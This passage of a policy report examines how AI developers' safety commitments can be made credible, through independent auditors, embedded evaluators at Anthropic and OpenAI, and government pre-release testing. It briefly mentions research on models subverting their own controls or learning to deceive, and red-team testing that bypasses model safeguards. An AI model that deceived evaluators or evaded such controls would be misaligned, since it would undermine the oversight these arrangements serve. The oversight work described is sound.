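The reform was easier to believe than a similar step by an AI developer would be, partly because anyone can check inflation against the target every month. A weak release board might approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster. The Bank also worked to a target chosen by an elected government, whereas a developer that chose its own safety target could set it low. A closer equivalent would be a safety standard set by a legislature and applied by an independent body.

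AI safety also has no equivalent of the index-linked bond. A developer's share price mainly reflects expected profits, and could rise on news that the developer had weakened its safeguards. But a commitment doesn't have to convince everyone. OMFIF's *Central bank credibility* (2026) argues that a central bank's credibility works through financial markets, and that the evidence does not show that "everyone knows" about it. A developer likewise mainly needs to convince people with the time and expertise to read its contracts, such as regulators, insurers and large customers.

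The government's undefined power to override the Bank is harder to judge. Expected inflation fell despite it, which suggests that a commitment can be credible even if it includes a way out. But as Spiegel points out, the government might use this power when it disagreed with the Bank, which is when a guarantee of independence matters most.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Bank's independence is a single case with no comparison group. A randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, gives stronger evidence about what happens when a company chooses and pays its own inspector.

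Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were probably inventing their readings. Plants paid 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the market.

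Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one:

- **Appointment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
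- **Checking.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- **Rewards.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers compared auditors' readings with repeat measurements at plants in both groups. Under the old system, 28.8% of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23.4 percentage points, to about 5%.

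Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for fine particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported readings just under the limit for most plants, where a false reading would attract little attention.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

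Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

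Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants received every part at once. The researchers argue that each part would have been weak alone. Auditors could have taken higher pay without doing more work, and an auditor who hoped to be rehired would have gained from a reputation for leniency even with occasional checks. Auditors' readings did rise when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

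### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, though they caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The conflict could clearly arise if an AI developer chooses and pays its evaluator. The Gujarat remedy would be harder to copy, for three reasons.

Duflo and colleagues had dozens of audit firms to assign, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. An evaluator may also need months to learn a developer's systems. The researchers suggest longer assignments for complex work of this kind. An outside body could, for instance, assign an evaluator to a developer for three years, and the developer would have no right to refuse.

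Random checks also work less well when there is little to check. Suppose an evaluator biases its report on every release in a developer's favour, and a second team repeats a random 20% of the evaluations and always detects the bias in those it repeats. The chance of catching the evaluator is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, over ten releases, but only 59% over four. To reach 89% over four releases, the second team would have to repeat about 42% of the evaluations. Checking individual tests within each release would help, because one release may involve hundreds of them.

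The larger difficulty is that honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while engineers measuring the same chimney should get roughly the same number. A repeat check would be most useful for narrower questions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it reported and whether another team gets the same scores.

More accurate reports would also change a developer's behaviour less if the penalties were small, as California's are under SB 53.

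### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves each new type of airliner, went further than Gujarat. It authorises certain Boeing employees to confirm on its behalf that parts of a design meet its rules. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA doesn't have to hire thousands of extra engineers, but they still work for Boeing. World of Aviation reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees.

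Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and pilots were largely unaware of it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

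The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff after an 18-month investigation, describes several failures to pass on information:

- In 2013, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer certification and more pilot training.
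- In 2016, one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA.
- In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not have to share this result with the FAA, and didn't.

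The committee's staff also found that competition with a new Airbus model put Boeing under heavy pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns.

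In 2021, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reached conclusions similar to those of the House majority, which had political reasons to be harsh. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so an outsider who checked only for compliance would have found little wrong.

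### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires makers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The act also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it bars manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work.

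The FAA had addressed many of the deficiencies by February 2021, according to *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (AIN, 2021), but the watchdog concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*). Two of the watchdog's 14 recommendations were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on how the FAA reviews new technology in existing aircraft models.

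Boeing's influence also seems to have continued after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of approving the aircraft to fly again.

The 737 MAX case shows how a regulator can have formal authority without real authority when the company controls what the regulator knows. It doesn't show how often delegation fails, because investigators studied it after two crashes, and the FAA had an excellent safety record before then.

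An AI developer's safety staff are in a similar position to Boeing's representatives. Both groups understand the product best, but their employer decides their pay and promotion. The safety staff usually have even less outside supervision, since most developers assess their own models and don't need a regulator to approve the result. The way Boeing presented MCAS also resembles a developer treating a major new feature as a small update to a model that reviewers have already approved.

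### Which features mattered

The three arrangements differ in who chose the decision-makers, who paid them, who checked their work and what others could see.

| Feature | Bank of England | Gujarat's new system | Boeing's representatives before the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Mostly by the government | At random, by the researchers | By Boeing, with FAA authorisation |
| Payment | By the Bank | From a central pool | By Boeing |
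| Independent checking | Official inflation figures | Repeat measurements of 20% of readings | An FAA office that relied heavily on Boeing's assessments |
| Visibility | Public minutes and votes | Reports to the regulator | Important test results stayed inside Boeing |

The British case suggests that the party giving up a decision can still help choose who makes it. Ministers chose most of the Bank's committee, but the public could see how each member voted and whether the government replaced those who disagreed with it. A plant in Gujarat, by contrast, could quietly hire a more lenient auditor. An AI developer that wants to appoint its own reviewers should therefore at least publish their votes.

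Payment affects auditors' reports most when it depends on what they find. Auditors in Gujarat were paid under both systems, but only the old one let a plant withhold future business from an auditor because it disliked a report. Paying reviewers in advance, or through a fund that another body controls, would therefore not help much if they hoped to work for the developer later.

The checker also needs a source of information that the company doesn't control. The engineers in Gujarat took their own samples, while the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what MCAS could do.

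Public visibility matters less for changing behaviour than for signalling. Gujarat's plants became cleaner because a regulator that could punish them received better reports, whether or not the public saw the reports. But outsiders learn little about a developer from supervision they can't see.

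## Outside evaluators inside the company

A developer can make its supervision visible by letting outsiders work inside the company and publish what they find. These embedded evaluators can't stop a release, but the developer gives up control over what they see and what they may say about it. A company that breaks its own rules would have more to lose from this than one that keeps them, so outsiders could learn something about a developer from its offer of access, provided the contract gives the evaluators real freedom.

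Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra but got four business days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

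Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that even longer tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, one of the worst incidents of 2026. The problem arose much earlier in development, so the paper concluded that evaluators need "employee-equivalent access". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how a developer monitors its AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

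### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-level access. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company said its assessors should have "editorial independence".

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies said they would, among other things, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could apparently comply by hiring a consultant for a week and publishing nothing.

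Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

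Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

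By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved in the evaluators' favour. The September pledges may have helped, because an evaluator could point to a public promise that the draft contract didn't match. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had also signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, such as independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

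### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator in September. It chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report.

The agreement closest to Amodei's pledge followed on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

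Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly say that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- **First tier.** Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
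- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
- **Third tier.** Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second tier.

Anthropic has surrendered some discretion to METR, because it can no longer decide which of METR's findings the public hears about. Anthropic could still refuse to renew the arrangement, but METR would keep what it had already learned.

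METR also relied on deep access for its report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own research, but redactions removed important evidence from the public version. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR said that the public version also lacked some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, so readers didn't have all the evidence they would need to dispute an alarming conclusion.

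That conclusion also largely agreed with what Anthropic had been saying about its progress. A finding the company disliked would be a better test of METR's independence, and METR had published one in May, before it had employee-level access. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". One of its objections was that the report relied too much on a small survey about the use of AI models.

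### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Each organisation has a different task:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
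- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. It and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
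- **Goodfire**, which builds tools for studying what happens inside a model, will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because the company helps build the systems that an independent evaluator would assess. The blogger thezvi compares the role to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Outsiders therefore have more reason to treat Goodfire's work as extra safety research than as a check on OpenAI.

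Apollo and Transluce have described the terms of their access in some detail. The table compares these with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see, with three main exceptions | Code, training data and intermediate versions of models, limited to agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs |
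| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees authorised by OpenAI | Researchers who can provide context |
| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

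OpenAI says METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI will provide versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records. This freedom is useful but limited, because someone else chose the run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour.

### Measured against employee-level access

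None of the four agreements gives the evaluators the same access as an employee. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level access. Apollo, which had called for employee-equivalent access in September, accepted much less in November and described the result as a first step.

OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If another employee approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk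 to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. For example, if an engineer said the monitoring software was switched off for a week in August, Apollo could check the records for the gap only if August was one of the agreed periods. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it apparently couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

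Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If it found a serious problem in an unreleased research model like the one that reached the internet in September, it couldn't tell the public.

However, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and can take complaints about access directly to the committee. This may be one of the most valuable terms, because the SSC otherwise seems to depend heavily on management for its information. An evaluator's complaint would also make it harder for the committee to claim later that it had not known about a problem.

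Critics say the agreements break Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the month before, recalled that evaluators were negotiating over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, "nobody had a good answer". Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessment that Transluce plans for 2027 would partly fill that gap by examining how test results affect decisions to release a model.

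Even so, OpenAI let in four organisations though no law required it to, and at least three of them have reputations to lose. The agreements fall well short of the pledge but give outsiders more access than they had a year ago.

### Secrets worth protecting

OpenAI has good reasons to limit access besides the risk of stolen weights. Details of its training methods could save a rival months of work, and METR now has staff inside Anthropic while it assesses OpenAI. Anthropic has the same worry, and withholds model architecture from evaluators partly because they can also work for other companies. It has also barred METR's embedded team from sharing its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

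OpenAI also argues that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Security is a good reason to make evaluators use company laptops, stay on the premises and undergo screening for conflicts of interest, but a weaker reason to let OpenAI choose which employees they interview. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can keep any employee's secrets equally well, whether or not OpenAI approved the interview. Anthropic faces similar risks from competitors and thieves, yet it gave METR much broader access a month earlier.

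Redactions are harder to judge, because information that would help a competitor may also show whether a model is dangerous. For example, a description of how a company rewards its models during training could reveal both a valuable technique and the reason a model learned to deceive. An outsider can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph which one the company wanted to hide.

Outsiders still benefit from knowing that the paragraph is missing. Suppose that one evaluation in five finds something embarrassing, and that the company redacts important evidence from 90% of those reports and, for ordinary commercial reasons, from 30% of the others. The table uses these invented figures to show what a reader can conclude.

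| What the reader knows | Chance that the evaluation found something embarrassing |
|---|---|
| Nothing about redactions | 20% |
| The company redacted important evidence | 43% |
| The company redacted nothing important | 3% |

In this example, more than half of the redacted reports still hide nothing embarrassing, so it would be unfair to assume the worst. But the company now loses trust whenever it redacts something important, which gives it a reason to redact less.

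METR and Redwood Research lacked this right in their pilot review at OpenAI in July and August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The November agreements are better in this respect.

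### Six days of investigation

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed what outside investigators can achieve inside a developer and how much they depend on its cooperation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI first allowed them two days, but they ended up with six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

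The investigators had too much material to read themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More time and people would have made the findings more reliable.

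The episode is still encouraging in some ways. The evaluators had enough expertise to notice that data were missing, and they got the data when they asked. They published an independent account of a serious failure within about six weeks of the attack. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time and had much to gain from an outside inquiry. A company might be less helpful after an incident that nobody else knew about.

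The evaluators also disclosed that they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that apart from OpenAI's redactions nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They said that in drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR took no payment for the work, so this deference came from wanting access rather than money.

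### Who chooses and who pays

Under all these agreements, the developer chooses its evaluator. Each Transluce staff member also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could misuse that power to keep out a researcher who is particularly critical of it. This would be harder if the company had to give the evaluator a written reason for each rejection.

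If such a contract is short, a developer doesn't need a right to end it early, because it can simply choose not to renew. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI has yet to settle the details of the longer assessment planned for 2027. Anthropic will see SecureBio's current review before deciding whether to give it more access. An evaluator that hopes for a second contract therefore has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors did.

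Several evaluators accept no payment from the developer. Transluce is unpaid for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR is also unpaid for its evaluations, but has received free access and usage from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

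METR can afford to refuse payment because donors support it. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and donations may not grow fast enough to pay for permanent teams at every frontier developer.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to other businesses, so a harsh report could hurt a larger commercial relationship. Anthropic defended the payment by citing the urgency of the work and the lack of a settled system for funding independent evaluation. It said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. That would be an improvement, particularly if whoever managed the fund also chose the evaluators.

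### A scale for audits

An "independent" evaluation can involve anything from a week with a finished model to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that would help outsiders tell these apart. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

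The audit would cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. It would look at the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally.

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** represents the best of current practice, as of January 2026. The auditors rely substantially on what the company tells them, and mostly judge a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
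- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader assessment of risks across the company. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any materially significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

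METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than any of OpenAI's four arrangements, because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. The OpenAI evaluators will see a good deal of non-public material, but each has a narrow question, so the four assessments together could still miss a problem that none of them covers, such as a manager ignoring a warning.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an audit's conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held. Expiry matters because a company may change a model days after an evaluator has tested it. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

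The contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could benefit from greater demand for audits. This is a reason for some caution about the proposal, though its rules on conflicts of interest and accreditation would also restrict these organisations. The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem. If governments required deep audits before enough people could do them, companies might get quick approvals from firms that didn't understand the models.

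### Laws on independent verification

A law could take away a developer's choice over whether to admit an evaluator and on what terms. California took a first step in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills in August. OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Its endorsement was little evidence of its intentions, because the bills were about to become law anyway.

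Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed the IVO model in June 2025. The government would license private organisations to test whether AI companies met safety criteria. A licence and a registry can help outsiders recognise a competent auditor, but on their own they don't oblige a developer to hire one or to show it anything sensitive.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. IVOs are a key provision, and Fathom helped draft the language. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has told one of the sponsors that the company supports the provision, and written that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures, and Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

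Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the largest developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing alone wouldn't prevent this, just as the threat of a ban didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest. A law on AI audits would therefore also need to set rules for who assigns and pays the auditor and what the developer must disclose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators have so little bargaining power that the law should specify how extensive their evaluations must be.

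If every developer had to admit auditors, agreeing to an audit would no longer distinguish a careful company from a hasty one. The audit's results still could, if the auditors were free to publish them. A developer could also distinguish itself by giving auditors more access than the law required, for example by letting them interview any employee without asking management first.

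## Government testing before release

A government that tests a model can use the results in ways a private evaluator can't, such as ordering its agencies to prepare or proposing a law. Under most current arrangements, it needs the developer's agreement to get access to a model before release. A developer that grants this access is no longer the only one that knows what its unreleased model can do, but it usually keeps the final decision on whether to release it.

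### How pre-deployment access works

Either the government asks for a model or the developer offers it. The two then have to agree on which version the testers get and for how long. Developers often keep changing a model until launch, so results from an early version may understate what the finished one can do.

The developer and the government testers must also decide which safeguards to switch off. Testers can measure what the model could do for a thief who copied it, or a user who got past its protections, by turning off the developer's classifiers, and can leave them on to measure how hard the protections are to get past. Testers also learn more in the same time if the developer provides documents and engineers who can explain the system. The two sides must also agree on who sees the results, and when. The developer needs them before launch to fix any problems, while ministers and the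 public may hear much later or not at all.

A test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, shows why time matters. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped staff at the US government's testing institute understand how the system was built, but they found two security flaws only when they attacked the version already released to the public. They first thought an attacker couldn't use the flaws, but after further analysis they developed an attack that worked about half the time.

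### From summit promises to signed agreements

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that several of them had still not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details they couldn't make public, but only "as appropriate".

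OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 its name had changed again, because President Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary.

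President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also required US developers to give the government some information before training their largest models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### The American review process

The current American process is based on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets these terms:

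| Question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides |
| Who starts the process? | A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered |
| How long does the government get? | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners" |
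| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government select them together |
| What protects the developer's secrets? | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure |
| Can the government refuse a release? | The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance |

The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so the process could apparently miss a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking. The 30-day testing period is also short. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, the minimum is often 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. That would leave two days to fix anything the testers found before the first partners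 got the model, though the public might not get it until later.

The order left the details to a framework that officials finished by 1 August but did not publish. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a private briefing. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both reports could be right if the companies had not yet seen the final version. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with other governments.

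Nobody has published a list of participants. Officials said they were working with many more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part.

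The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. A small developer can't read the classified threshold, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

### Two launches the government held up

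The government interfered with two launches in June 2026, before the framework was finished. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which the company had released days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

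Officials worried that people could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that CNN identified as Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable's, though Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Neither side explained what had changed technically.

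On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", and the company warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, 12 days after OpenAI had planned one.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which argues that the process is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is an advocacy group that often opposes Trump, but critics elsewhere agree. By late June, FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the order as a disguised licensing system. Although the order's text contradicts these critics, the events of June support their view. OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best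 models offline, so it had strong reasons to accept a request it could legally have refused.

### Britain's institute and GPT-6 Astra

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests what models can do and tries to break their safeguards, but it depends on companies to supply the models. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. By December 2025, after two years of testing, it could get around the safeguards of every system it had tried, according to a government announcement, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI has no power to delay a release, and no company appears to have said publicly that it postponed one at AISI's request.

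AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows how the timing can limit a test's influence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| Before the public release | AISI tests Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra, starting with selected customers, according to AFP |
| 28 September | AISI publishes its findings |

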